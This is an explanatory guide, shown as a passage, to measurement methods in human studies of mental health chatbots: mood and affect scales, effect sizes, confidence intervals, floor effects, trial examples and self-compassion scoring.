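# Measuring emotional change and user experience in human studies of mental health chatbots

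## What these studies measure, and the basic terms

A mental health chatbot is a program that talks with a person, usually by text, to improve how that person feels or copes. The simplest test researchers run on people takes about 15 minutes. A student rates her mood from 0 (very bad) to 10 (very good), talks to the chatbot for ten minutes, and rates her mood again. Suppose 30 students do this and their average rating rises from 5.0 to 6.0.

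The one-point rise can be credited to the chatbot only if four conditions hold. The rating must track mood rather than something else, such as politeness towards the people running the study. It must be stable enough that a one-point change is more than random fluctuation. The students' mood must not have been about to improve anyway, perhaps because they had just left a seminar. And the rise must be larger than chance differences in which 30 students were recruited could explain. Even then, the result only concerns mood across ten minutes. Finding out whether anyone is less depressed a month later requires a different measurement.

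### Five outcomes

Affect is how good or bad, and how activated or calm, a person feels. Momentary affect is affect at a given moment, and comparing it just before and after a conversation shows whether the person feels better. In *GenAI-DBT*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) had students tap one of five emoji, from crying to very happy, before and after each session of mindfulness practice. Many researchers score positive and negative affect separately because one can change without the other. In *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, Yesil (2026) summarises a meta-analysis (a calculation that pools many trials) in which chatbots moderately reduced negative affect but did not significantly increase positive affect.

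To find out whether a person's depression or anxiety has eased over a period of weeks, researchers usually use a symptom scale such as the PHQ-9 (nine questions on depression, total score 0 to 27) or the GAD-7 (seven questions on anxiety). Both ask about the past two weeks, so a ten-minute conversation can hardly change an honest answer. Even a chatbot that lifts someone's mood for an hour every evening might not change their PHQ-9 score.

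General well-being is how well a person's life is going, including their satisfaction, sense of purpose and relationships, as well as whether they have symptoms. A chatbot's effect on well-being can't be inferred from its effect on depression. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health* (2023) found a fair-sized reduction in depression (an effect size of 0.64, explained below) but no reliable gain in overall well-being (0.32, with a margin of error that included zero). In contrast, *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of reviews, lists an earlier meta-analysis of 32 trials that found nearly equal effects on depression (0.29) and well-being (0.27).

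Self-compassion means treating oneself kindly and without harsh judgment when one suffers or fails. It is distinct from mood. A student who feels wretched after failing an exam may still speak to herself as she would to a friend. If another student is in a good mood but berates herself over a typo, a chatbot could teach her to be kinder to herself without changing her mood rating.

Experience of the system covers what using it was like and whether people keep using it. *Evaluating Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (Jabir, Martinengo and colleagues, 2023) includes under this heading both what users report, such as satisfaction and ease of use, and what the software logs, such as sessions and minutes. These two kinds of measure can also give different results. In the trial by Ye and colleagues, students with a general-purpose chatbot gave the highest average usability rating, 76.7 out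 of 100, against 73.4 for a purpose-built system, but they met the weekly practice target in only 42% of weeks, against 71% for the purpose-built system. With about fourteen students in each group, either gap could be due to chance, but the ratings alone would not have shown the difference in practice.

Experience is also the easiest of the five to measure, and researchers often rely on it, but a person can enjoy a chatbot that doesn't improve her depression. *A Scoping Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support* found 36 studies in which people used a language model for support; 23 measured user experience and 12 measured clinical outcomes.

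The other results in Ye and colleagues show how much a study's conclusion can depend on the choice of outcome. A team that chose its outcome after seeing the data from these 42 people could have reported either a success or a failure. When software scored how positive the students' messages were, the scores rose much more within sessions with the purpose-built system than with the general-purpose one (4.28 points against 1.59 on a ten-point scale). The students' own mood ratings did not differ significantly between the systems, and neither did their scores on mindfulness and emotion regulation questionnaires after 30 days.

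### The systems under test

A scripted or rule-based chatbot follows a decision tree. The user's words or button presses select a branch, which leads to a reply that a person wrote in advance. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) gives Woebot, Wysa and Tess as well-known examples. Researchers can read everything such a chatbot might send before the study begins.

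A large language model composes each reply anew, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of text, so two participants in the same trial never have quite the same conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose examples. Their makers did not design them around a course of therapy, but many people use them for support.

Other developers build a mental health system around a language model. Ye and colleagues tested one that teaches skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who struggle to manage strong emotions. The program identifies a relevant skill, asks about the user's situation, guides the user through a practice scenario based on it and gives feedback. Written instructions and a curated library of therapy material constrain what the model produces. A second group in the trial used a general-purpose chatbot with the same course content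 and conversational layer but without this therapeutic design, and a third group had the content on static web pages. Comparing the two chatbots therefore tests the effect of the therapeutic design, while comparing the general-purpose chatbot with the web pages tests the effect of conversation.

These categories overlap. The 2017 version of Woebot had predefined replies but used language processing at certain points in its conversation tree (Hawke, Hou and colleagues, 2025, *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*), and Wysa has since added generative technology to its scripted system. Readers therefore can't infer much about what participants used from the term "AI chatbot" in a paper's title.

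### A short history

Joseph Weizenbaum programmed ELIZA, the first chatbot, to play a psychotherapist in 1966. In 2017, researchers tested the scripted chatbot Woebot on 70 students in a two-week trial, and a trial of Tess with 75 participants followed. For years afterward, most studies were small and tested scripted programs. *Current Landscape and Future Directions for Mental Health Conversational Agents for Youth* (Park, Singh and Wisniewski, 2025) reviewed 39 studies published up to February 2024 and found mostly rule-based prototypes, with fewer than 100 participants in 28 of the studies. In 2025, Woebot's makers withdrew the app, and a team at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a generative system, in 210 adults. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) calls Therabot the first generative mental health chatbot to show clinical results in a published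 trial. That depends on what counts as generative, since *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also includes XiaoE, which a 2022 trial tested on 148 young adults with depressive symptoms. In January 2026, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* reported a trial across several institutions of a system meant to strengthen well-being before distress becomes severe. By November, a meta-analysis summarised by Yesil had pooled 20 trials. It found a small average benefit for depression, no statistically reliable benefit for anxiety, and a high risk of bias in 14 of the trials. The same month, *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reported a null result in people around the time of childbirth.

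### The basic terms, worked through one study

Take the 30 students again, whose average mood rose from 5.0 to 6.0.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from noise. Suppose the students' ratings have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 2 points, which makes the variance 2² = 4. If 1 of those 4 units is noise, reliability is 3/4, or 0.75. Even at this reliability, a student whose mood has not changed will give two ratings a point or more apart about half the time, so a one-point rise in one student's rating is very weak evidence of a real change. The group average is more dependable, because averaging across 30 students shrinks the noise in the mean change to about a quarter of a point. Reliability also matters when people score text. When two raters independently scored 68 of the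 students' messages for Ye and colleagues, their agreement was 0.80 on an index where 1 is perfect.

Validity is whether a score measures what the researchers take it to measure. A scale can give consistent scores and still lack validity. Suppose 100 people answer a home-made question, "How much better do you feel?", along with an established mood questionnaire and a question about satisfaction with the chatbot. If the home-made answers correlate 0.2 with mood and 0.7 with satisfaction, the question is mostly measuring satisfaction. Studies often lack checks like this. Jabir and colleagues found 203 measuring instruments in 32 studies. The researchers cited no evidence of validity for 107 of them, and had written or adapted 95 of those 107 for their own studies. A good scale can also lose validity when it is used under different conditions. Golden and Aboujaoude point out that the evidence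 for the PHQ-9 comes from fixed wording in a fixed order, so scores may not be equivalent when a chatbot rephrases the questions in conversation.

A comparison condition is what other participants get instead of the chatbot. Suppose another 30 students read a self-help leaflet for ten minutes and go from 5.0 to 5.4. Then 0.4 of the chatbot's one-point rise probably came from spending time with any sensible material, leaving 0.6 that could be due to the chatbot. In the 30-day trial by Ye and colleagues, students using the purpose-built system improved by 7.1 points on a questionnaire about difficulty regulating emotions, but those given static web pages improved by 6.3, and those given a general-purpose chatbot by 8.5. Because every group received something, we can't tell whether all three formats helped or whether students would have improved over a month anyway. Of the 36 studies in *A Scoping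 Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support*, 26 had no control group, which makes their results even harder to interpret.

A confound is something that differs between the groups and also affects the outcome. For example, if the students choose between the chatbot and the leaflet themselves, two thirds of the chatbot group might come in the evening, compared with one third of the leaflet group. If evening students gain 0.9 points more whichever option they use, the difference in timing alone produces a gap of 0.3 points between the groups, which is half of the chatbot's apparent advantage.

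Randomisation assigns people to groups by chance, so their group doesn't depend on the hour of the day or on anything else about them, including things nobody thought to record. If 20 of the 60 students slept badly, about ten of them will land in each group, though a split of 13 to 7 or worse turns up in roughly one draw in six. Randomisation makes groups alike on average, but in a small trial they can still differ noticeably by chance.

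An effect size puts the remaining difference on a common scale, so that a result in emoji can stand beside a result on the PHQ-9. The usual one, Cohen's d, is the difference between the two group means (M) divided by their pooled standard deviation:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD_pooled

SD_pooled = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

Here n is the number of people in a group and s is its standard deviation. If both groups have a standard deviation of 2 after the ten minutes, d = (6.0 − 5.4) / 2 = 0.30. Hedges' g corrects a slight upward bias in small samples by multiplying d by 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of people. For 60 students, g is 0.296. In *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the customary labels of small for 0.2, medium for 0.5 and large for 0.8. These labels need care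 because d depends on how much scores vary within the sample. Among students who start out much alike, with a standard deviation of 1, the same 0.6-point difference would give a d of 0.6.

A confidence interval shows how far chance might have shifted the result. Researchers compute a 95% interval by a method that would produce a range containing the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For the 0.6-point difference with 30 students per group, the interval runs from −0.43 to 1.63. This range includes zero, so the chatbot may have done no better than the leaflet, and researchers would call the difference "not significant". With 120 students per group and the same averages, the interval runs from 0.09 to 1.11, which excludes zero.

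A result that is "not significant" can be evidence of little or no effect, or it can be too imprecise to show whether there is one. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled eight studies with 1,161 participants and found an effect on anxiety of d = −0.029, with an interval from −0.145 to 0.087 (negative numbers mean fewer symptoms). Even the most favorable end of that interval falls short of a "small" effect, so the result is decent evidence that these chatbots, on average, do little for anxiety. Du and colleagues, who count improvement as positive, found g = 0.407 for language-model chatbots and depression, with an interval from −0.734 to 1.550. That result is compatible with a very large benefit and with considerable harm.

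## Choosing a scale for mood and affect

The 30 students who rated their mood from 0 to 10 gave a single number each time, so a bored student and a frightened one might both have answered 3. To tell such feelings apart, researchers have to decide which dimensions of affect to measure, and they mostly use one of two schemes.

The first scheme's dimensions are valence (how unpleasant or pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how calm or activated the person is). Excitement is pleasant with high arousal, and relaxation is pleasant with low arousal. The second scheme uses positive and negative affect, terms that have narrower meanings here than in everyday use. Watson, Clark and Tellegen (1988), in *Development and Validation of Brief Measures of Positive and Negative Affect*, describe high positive affect as energy, concentration and pleasurable engagement, and low positive affect as sadness and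 lethargy. High negative affect is distress of many kinds, including anger, guilt and fear, and low negative affect is calm. The two schemes describe the same range of feelings, with the axes rotated by about 45 degrees. A calm, contented person is therefore high on valence but only moderate on positive affect, which matters a good deal when a chatbot is meant to calm people.

### Scoring a PANAS by hand

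Watson and his co-authors built the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), which is still one of the standard scales. People rate 20 words from 1 (very slightly or not at all) to 5 (extremely). Under the scoring rule that Brandeis University distributes, the researcher adds up the ratings for the ten positive and ten negative words separately, so each total runs from 10 to 50.

Here is a student's form just before and just after she talks to a chatbot about a failed exam (the numbers are invented).

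| Positive word | Before | After | Negative word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| interested | 3 | 3 | distressed | 4 | 2 |
| excited | 2 | 1 | upset | 4 | 2 |
| strong | 2 | 3 | guilty | 2 | 2 |
| enthusiastic | 2 | 2 | scared | 2 | 1 |
| proud | 1 | 2 | hostile | 1 | 1 |
| alert | 4 | 3 | irritable | 2 | 1 |
| inspired | 2 | 2 | ashamed | 3 | 2 |
| determined | 3 | 3 | nervous | 4 | 2 |
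| attentive | 3 | 3 | jittery | 3 | 2 |
| active | 3 | 2 | afraid | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **25** | **24** | **Total** | **27** | **16** |

Her negative affect fell by 11 points and her positive affect hardly moved. She is much less distressed, but no more enthusiastic than before.

Suppose the researcher had subtracted the negative affect total from the positive one to get a single "mood balance", which would have risen by 10, from −2 to 8. A second student whose positive affect rose from 25 to 35 while her negative affect stayed at 27 would show the same gain, but she would be as distressed as before. Anyone deciding whether to offer the chatbot to distressed students would want to know which of these had happened, so the researcher needs to report the two totals separately.

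The two totals also respond to different things in daily life. In one diary study described by Watson and colleagues, 80 people filled in a PANAS every evening for five to seven weeks. On stressful days their negative affect was higher, but their positive affect was not reliably lower. Time spent with friends was associated mainly with positive affect. A chatbot that helps people cope with deadlines might therefore change only negative affect, while one that encourages them to call a friend might change only positive affect. The meta-analysis that Yesil summarises also found a reliable change only in negative affect.

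Positive and negative affect are not always this independent. Watson and colleagues started with 60 mood words and kept only those strongly related to one dimension and barely related to the other, which partly built in the independence. Their two totals correlated between −0.12 and −0.23, depending on the period people were rating. *The Hedonic and Arousal Affect Scale (HAAS)* (Roca, Vázquez and Ondé, 2023) used a broader set of words with 525 adults and found a correlation of −0.57. On some scales, then, one score will often fall as the other rises, and researchers can only tell by looking at both.

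For studies with little time, Edmund Thompson published a ten-word version of the PANAS in 2007. It keeps *alert*, *inspired*, *determined*, *attentive* and *active* for positive affect and *upset*, *hostile*, *ashamed*, *nervous* and *afraid* for negative affect, so each total runs from 5 to 25. University of Connecticut's *Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS)* also lists a version for school-aged children.

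### What a list of energetic words can miss

None of the 20 PANAS words describes being calm, content or sad. Roca and colleagues point out that the scale can therefore miss the effect of programmes such as mindfulness training, which are expected to shift people towards quieter feelings.

A student might arrive slightly tense, with a positive affect total of 30 and a negative affect total of 13, and relax after the chatbot leads her through a breathing exercise. Her ratings for *nervous* and *jittery* each drop by a point, and so do her ratings for *alert* and *active*, so her totals fall to 28 and 11. By these totals she has lost as much positive affect as negative affect, although she feels distinctly better.

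If calm is treated as low negative affect, the PANAS can measure an increase in calm only in people whose negative affect score has room to fall. The student with the failed exam started 17 points above the minimum, which left enough room. Someone who starts at 11 or 12 can drop only a point or two before reaching the minimum of 10, however much calmer they become.

The Subcomponents of Affect Scale, or SAS, includes the missing words. It has 18 adjectives in six groups of three, and people rate how accurately each describes them from 0 (not at all accurate) to 4 (extremely accurate):

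- calm: *calm*, *at ease*, *relaxed*
- well-being: *happy*, *cheerful*, *pleased*
- vigour: *full of pep*, *lively*, *energetic*
- depression: *sad*, *unhappy*, *depressed*
- anxiety: *on edge*, *tense*, *nervous*
- anger: *hostile*, *angry*, *resentful*

Each group gives a score from 0 to 12, and the positive and negative totals each run from 0 to 36. The researcher chooses the recall period. Sheldon Cohen's group compiled the list in 2003 for health research, and Jenkins, Cross and colleagues (2023) later named it and tested its structure in *The subcomponents of affect scale (SAS)*. They used data from 610 adults who had rated their feelings on seven evenings, most of them in quarantine for experiments on the common cold. Reliability averaged 0.93 for the positive total and 0.84 for the negative total. The anxiety group was less reliable, averaging 0.63 and falling to 0.51 on one evening.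 Because anxiety is often the feeling of most interest in chatbot studies, it is safer to rely on the negative total or add a separate anxiety measure.

The usual choice for measuring momentary anxiety is the state form of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory (STAI), which Charles Spielberger and his co-authors published in 1970. People read 20 statements about how they feel at the moment and answer each on a four-point scale, from "not at all" to "very much so". Totals run from 20 to 80, with higher scores for more anxiety. Researchers have used it around surgery, exams and job interviews, so it suits a chatbot that people use before something stressful. Some statements describe feeling calm, relaxed or content and are scored in reverse, so the scale can pick up a calming effect. But Watson and colleagues noticed that it also includes feeling joyful, rested and self-confident. In their data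 it correlated 0.51 with negative affect and −0.35 with positive affect. A lower total therefore doesn't show whether people are less tense, more cheerful or both.

Roca and colleagues offer their own shorter alternative, the HAAS. It has 12 words, three for each combination of pleasant or unpleasant with high or low arousal. Reliability for these three-word groups ranged from 0.71 to 0.83. Roca and colleagues developed the scale in Spanish, mostly with university-educated adults, so a team working in another language should test its translation first.

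### Pictures, grids and sliders

Reading 20 words twice in 15 minutes is tedious, and people with limited English may not know the word *jittery*. Several instruments measure valence and arousal directly with only two or three responses.

The Self-Assessment Manikin, or SAM, consists of rows of drawn figures. In the pleasure row they go from frowning to smiling, and in the arousal row from sleepy to wide awake. A third row, for dominance (how much in control a person feels), goes from a tiny figure to a very large one. People mark a figure or the space between two figures, which usually gives a score from 1 to 9 for each row. In *Measuring emotion* (1994), Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang compared these three judgments with an older questionnaire that required 18.

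Betella and Verschure (2016) report in *The Affective Slider* that their participants often asked what SAM's figures meant, even after reading the official instructions, which run to more than 500 words. Their alternative replaces the figures with two sliders, one from an unhappy to a happy face and one from a sleepy to a wide-awake face, and has no written instructions. In their online test, 153 people rated photographs with SAM and 156 others rated photographs with the sliders. The average ratings of the photographs correlated 0.85 for pleasure and 0.86 for arousal. These are good results, but averaging over several raters removes much of the noise in individual answers. The test shows that the two tools order pictures in much the same way. The study did not test whether the sliders can follow one person's mood through a conversation.

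People fill in the Affect Grid by marking one cell in a 9-by-9 square, where pleasantness increases from left to right and arousal from bottom to top. On CUNY's (2024) handout, the corners are labelled "stress", "excitement", "depression" and "relaxation". If a student moves from column 3, row 8 to column 7, row 3, which is away from stress and towards relaxation, the researcher records a gain of 4 in pleasantness and a drop of 5 in arousal. *Affect Grid* (Russell, Weiss and Mendelsohn, 1989) reports adequate reliability and validity in four studies where college students rated their own mood, emotion words and facial expressions. Aalto University's *Affect Grid* entry describes the grid as simple to use but "not widely validated".

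All three tools clearly show a calming effect as a rise in pleasure and a fall in arousal, but they can't record mixed feelings. A bereaved man who feels both comforted and sad after a conversation has to put a single mark somewhere in the middle, just as someone who feels very little would. A PANAS or SAS form would at least give him two scores.

Cloos, Siepe and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Consistency of Visual Analog Scales in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, tested whether Norwegian adults could hit the point they meant on a phone slider at the end of a 30-day study. When asked to enter exactly 31 on a slider from 0 to 100 in one attempt, 87% landed between 30 and 32. Differences in what the numbers mean to people were a bigger problem. When asked which point on a 0-to-100 happiness slider meant "neutral", 82% chose somewhere from 45 to 55, and the rest tended to pick a point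 close to their own average over the month. A 60 can therefore mean "happier than neutral" for one person and "my normal" for another. Comparing each person with herself removes much of this difference, which is another reason to measure before as well as after. Cloos and colleagues also showed the slider without a starting position, because earlier research suggested that a marker placed at the midpoint can distort the answers.

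### One question instead of twenty

The quickest measure is the question "How happy are you right now?", answered with a slider or a row of numbers. Researchers can repeat it many times. In the experiment in *Stronger coupling of emotional instability with reward processing in borderline personality disorder*, participants playing a gambling game rated their happiness from 1 to 100 after every two or three decisions. They had nine seconds for each answer, which is too short to complete the PANAS. The words "right now" are essential because, as *Between Pleasure and Contentment* explains, "How happy are you with your life in general?" belongs to a different component of happiness.

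What the single question loses is reliability, because a slip or a misreading has nothing to cancel it out. The PANAS figures give a rough idea of the loss. If a scale of k similar items has reliability α, one item alone has a reliability of about

r₁ = α / [k − (k − 1)α]

For momentary positive affect, Watson and colleagues found α = 0.89 with ten words, which implies a reliability of 0.89 / (10 − 9 × 0.89), or about 0.45, for one word. Lower reliability makes a real difference between groups look smaller in standard deviations, so a study using one such word would need about twice as many participants as a study using all ten to detect the same difference. A general question about happiness may do better than a single adjective such as *proud*, since it covers more of a person's mood, but how much better is hard to say. In *Chasing consistency*, Vanhasbroeck, Vanbelle and colleagues describe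 the extent of measurement error in repeated affect ratings as an open question.

Asking more often makes up for some of the lost reliability. If the goal is to measure a person's average mood over a day, four answers with a reliability of 0.45 each have a combined reliability of about 0.77, provided their errors are independent. This doesn't help when comparing mood before and after a single conversation, because each moment happens only once. Two or three extra questions at each point are then a better use of the participant's time.

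Most published reliability figures measure how well a scale tells people apart, so they may not apply to a chatbot study, which has to detect change within a person. In *Social Mismatch and Affective Wellbeing*, a phone study with four mood words per dimension, reliability between people was 0.83 for positive affect and 0.80 for negative affect, but within people it was 0.74 and 0.68. The nine positive words of the SAS were more reliable, at 0.97 between people and 0.86 within them, in *Emotional synchrony in family networks is linked to adolescent well-being*, where family members rated their feelings three times a day.

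### "Right now" or "past week"

A scale that covers the past week is no better suited to measuring the effect of a ten-minute conversation than the PHQ-9, which covers the past two weeks. If a student's answers change within fifteen minutes, the change comes from her current mood affecting her memory of that period, or from a wish to show improvement.

Asking only how participants feel "right now" is a mistake in a study lasting several weeks, because the answer depends heavily on things like whether a participant has an exam that afternoon. Time of day matters too. In two studies that Watson and colleagues describe, people rated their mood every three waking hours for a week. Their positive affect rose through the morning, held steady and fell in the evening. A team that takes its first measurement at 9 a.m. and its last at noon may mistake this normal morning rise for an effect of the chatbot.

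Wording alone can shift scores by as much as a successful treatment. Watson and colleagues gave the PANAS to large groups with different recall periods:

| Recall period | Positive affect, mean (SD) | Negative affect, mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Right now | 29.7 (7.9) | 14.8 (5.4) |
| Today | 29.1 (8.3) | 16.3 (6.4) |
| Past few days | 33.3 (7.2) | 17.4 (6.2) |
| Past few weeks | 32.0 (7.0) | 19.5 (7.0) |
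| Past year | 36.2 (6.3) | 22.1 (6.4) |

Average scores tend to be higher when a scale asks about a longer period, because a longer period is more likely to include some strong feelings. If a team asked about the past few weeks at the start of a study and about the present moment at the end, negative affect could fall by 4.7 points (a d of about 0.76) even if no one felt different. Differences in wording can distort comparisons between papers in the same way.

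Asking about longer periods also gives steadier scores. When 101 students repeated the scales after eight weeks, their two negative affect scores correlated at 0.45 when they rated how they felt "right now" and at 0.71 when they rated how they felt in general. Steady scores are useful for describing what someone is usually like, but a scale that hardly changes over two months is poor at detecting a chatbot's effect in that time. For a study of several weeks, "past week" is a reasonable compromise.

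### People who already feel well

Many chatbot studies recruit students or members of the public who are not particularly unhappy, which leaves little room for improvement on some scales. This problem is called a floor effect. On the PANAS, momentary negative affect averaged 14.8 in Watson and colleagues' sample, and the lowest possible score is 10. The average person could therefore improve by at most 4.8 points, which is less than one standard deviation. Suppose three students start at 10, 12 and 18, and a chatbot helps each of them by an amount that would be 4 points on a scale that extended lower. Their new scores are 10, 10 and 14, so the average recorded improvement is 2 points, half the actual benefit.

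A ceiling effect occurs when people start so close to the top of a scale that it can't register much improvement. In *The reciprocal effects of physical activity and happiness in adolescents*, young people rated their momentary happiness at 75.8 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 16.5. An average participant's rating could rise by about one and a half standard deviations, but a rating that started at 95 could rise by only 5 points, while still having plenty of room to fall.

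A small pilot is the simplest way to check that participants' scores have room to improve. If a third of the participants already have the best possible score before they use the chatbot, the team needs a different scale or different participants. Positive affect scores on the PANAS have much more room to improve in ordinary samples, where they average 29.7 out of 50. Recruiting only distressed people also leaves room for improvement, but their scores are likely to improve somewhat even without the chatbot.

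### Two trials that used these scales

Flourish is a phone app in which a chatbot called Sunnie talks with users about their mood and suggests short exercises. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* reports a trial of the app, conducted when Sunnie ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o models. The 486 participants, all undergraduates at three US institutions, either received the app and were asked to use it at least two days a week, or went on a waitlist. They filled in the SAS at the start and after two, four and six weeks. The table shows the change in each group's average from the first survey to the last.

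| SAS score | App group | Waitlist group | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive affect (0–36) | +0.45 | −1.27 | +1.72 |
| Calm (0–12) | +0.56 | −0.10 | +0.66 |
| Well-being (0–12) | +0.01 | −0.52 | +0.53 |
| Vigour (0–12) | −0.09 | −0.65 | +0.56 |
| Negative affect (0–36) | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.05 |

At week six, positive affect averaged 19.38 in the app group and 17.21 in the waitlist group, an effect size of d = 0.33. (The paper's regression coefficient is 1.09, half the difference between the averages, probably because of how the analysis coded the two groups.) Most of the difference arose because the waitlist group became less positive during the term. Negative affect changed almost identically in both groups. A floor effect is unlikely to explain this, since negative affect started at about 13 out of 36 and its anxiety component at about 6 out of 12.

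The paper reports significant effects for calm and well-being but not for vigour, and suggests that the app mainly helped with quieter positive feelings. The averages support this only weakly. Calm was the only positive component that clearly rose among app users, so a scale made of energetic words would have shown no improvement within that group. But relative to the waitlist, the effect on vigour was about as large as the effect on well-being, and the fact that only one of them was significant doesn't establish that they differ.

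The app group also did better on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a general measure called flourishing, but the app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. The p-values (the probability of a difference at least this large if the app had no effect) for positive affect and these five other gains were all between 0.02 and 0.05. The main analysis tested eight well-being outcomes, so a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.006, which none of the six gains meets. Two of the six authors work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it. The finding on positive affect is encouraging, but it needs to be repeated independently, preferably with a comparison group that also gets something to do.

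The second trial produced no clear pattern. *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) tested a diet-coaching chatbot for seven weeks. One group of 26 people got fixed messages about their food diaries, a second group of 27 got the same messages reworded by a language model, and a third group of 28 got the reworded messages plus supportive counselling from a language model. At the end of each week, everyone filled in a PANAS about that week. The researchers expected the counselling group to gain the most emotionally.

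In the group that received counselling, positive affect averaged 14.30 in both the first and the last week, and negative affect rose from 8.26 to 8.78. The group with reworded messages and no counselling improved the most, with positive affect rising by 1.96 points and negative affect falling by 0.92. The group with fixed messages hardly changed. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that counselling made people feel worse or that rewording helped.

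The choice and timing of the scale made an effect harder to find. People filled in their first PANAS after a week with the chatbot, so the starting score already included any benefit from that week. The two groups with the lowest negative affect started at about 8.3 and 8.6, so their scores could not fall far on a short form with a minimum of 5. The group that improved most started at 10.69 and had more room to improve. The samples were also small, so comparing final scores between two groups had a less than even chance of detecting a medium effect of 0.5. Li and colleagues cite Thompson's short form, but the emotions they discuss include *enthusiastic* and *scared*, which are not among its ten words. A team repeating the study would need the actual questionnaire to get comparable scores.

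### Matching the scale to the study

For most chatbot studies the SAS is a good default, because it has separate positive and negative totals and includes calm. The main reasons to choose something else are lack of time, a specific interest in anxiety, and a need to compare results with earlier PANAS studies.

| Type of study | Suitable scale | Recall period | Points to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session, measured just before and after | SAS; two sliders for valence and arousal if there is under a minute; STAI state form if the target is anxiety | "Right now", both times | Many people near the floor for negative affect; a single question is too noisy for judging one person's change |
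| Daily use, with one or more ratings a day | Two sliders, or a short word list such as the HAAS | "Right now", at fixed times of day | Participants tire of long forms; no preset slider position; average several ratings per person |
| Several weeks, with weekly or fortnightly surveys | SAS, or PANAS if energy and distress are the targets | "Past week", with identical wording throughout | First measurement before anyone uses the chatbot; report both totals |

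## Measuring self-compassion, symptoms and well-being

Researchers measure self-compassion, symptoms and well-being with separate scales, and several of these cover too long a period for a short study to change the scores much.

### The Self-Compassion Scale

Most researchers who measure self-compassion use the Self-Compassion Scale (SCS), which Kristin Neff published in 2003. People rate 26 statements about how they typically treat themselves in difficult times, from 1 (almost never) to 5 (almost always). The statements form six subscales, in three opposing pairs. Self-kindness is the opposite of self-judgment. Common humanity, which means seeing failure and pain as things everyone goes through, is the opposite of isolation. Mindfulness here means keeping a balanced view of painful feelings, and its opposite is over-identification, or getting swept up in them.

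High scores on self-judgment, isolation and over-identification indicate a lack of self-compassion, so the researcher reverses those answers (5 becomes 1, 4 becomes 2, and so on). The total score is the average of the six subscale averages. The following example uses an invented student's answers and the scoring key in Neff (2021), *Self-Compassion Scale (SCS)*.

| Subscale | Statements | Average answer | After reversal |
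|---|---|---|---|
| Self-kindness | 5 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Self-judgment | 5 | 4.20 | 1.80 |
| Common humanity | 4 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Isolation | 4 | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| Mindfulness | 4 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Over-identification | 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| **Average of the six** | | **3.39** | **2.41** |

Her score is 2.41. There are no clinical norms, but as a rough guide Neff treats scores below 2.5 as low and scores above 3.5 as high. A researcher who forgot the reversal would record 3.39 and think her self-compassion was moderate. Worse, if a chatbot made her kinder to herself and less harsh by equal amounts, the unreversed average would not change.

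The total score had a retest reliability of 0.93 over three weeks in Neff's early work with students. Such high stability suits a measure of habits, but it can be a drawback in a two-week chatbot study, because a student who has had no setback in that time has had little occasion to treat herself differently.

### Shorter forms and a form for single sessions

A 12-statement short form has two statements per subscale. In *Construction and factorial validation of a short form of the Self-Compassion Scale* (2011), its total score had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the full scale's total. Swami, Tran and colleagues (2025) report in *Self-Compassion Around the World* that researchers came to prefer the overall score because the two-statement subscales were generally not reliable enough.

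Both forms ask how people typically behave, so neither suits a single conversation. Neff, Tóth-Király and colleagues (2021) rewrote the statements for the present moment in *The Development and Validation of the State Self-Compassion Scale*. "I'm kind to myself when I'm experiencing suffering" became "I'm being kind to myself". People first think of something painful or difficult in their life right now, then rate each statement from 1 (not at all true) to 5 (very true). The long state form has 18 statements and the short one has six, one per subscale. To score the short form, the researcher reverses the second, fourth and sixth answers and averages all six (*State Self Compassion Scales*, 2020). Neff and colleagues also gave the scales to 411 students after an exercise meant to induce self-compassion. The statements still grouped the same way, which supports using the scales before and after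 a conversation.

People should think about the same problem when they rate their self-compassion before and after the conversation. If a student thinks about a failed exam the first time and an untidy kitchen the second, her score may rise only because it is easier to forgive herself for the kitchen. Thinking about a painful situation may also lower her mood, so it is safer to ask any mood questions first.

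### One score or two

Researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether the six subscales of the Self-Compassion Scale should be combined into one total score. In *A Reconsideration of the Self-Compassion Scale's Total Score*, López, Sanderman and colleagues (2015) analysed answers from 1,643 people in the general community. They could not confirm the six-part structure and argued for distinguishing self-compassion from self-criticism.

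The critics mainly worry that the negative statements partly measure distress. Someone who often feels alone in her failures may simply be depressed, which would make the link between low self-compassion and depression partly circular. *Psychometric validation of the self-compassion scale* describes this as a concern that the negative items inflate the relationship with mental illness. A study that Neff and colleagues cite illustrates the concern, since isolation accounted for 18% of the variation in depressive symptoms and self-kindness for only 2%. If the critics are right, a chatbot that only cheers people up could raise their SCS total without teaching them to be kinder to themselves.

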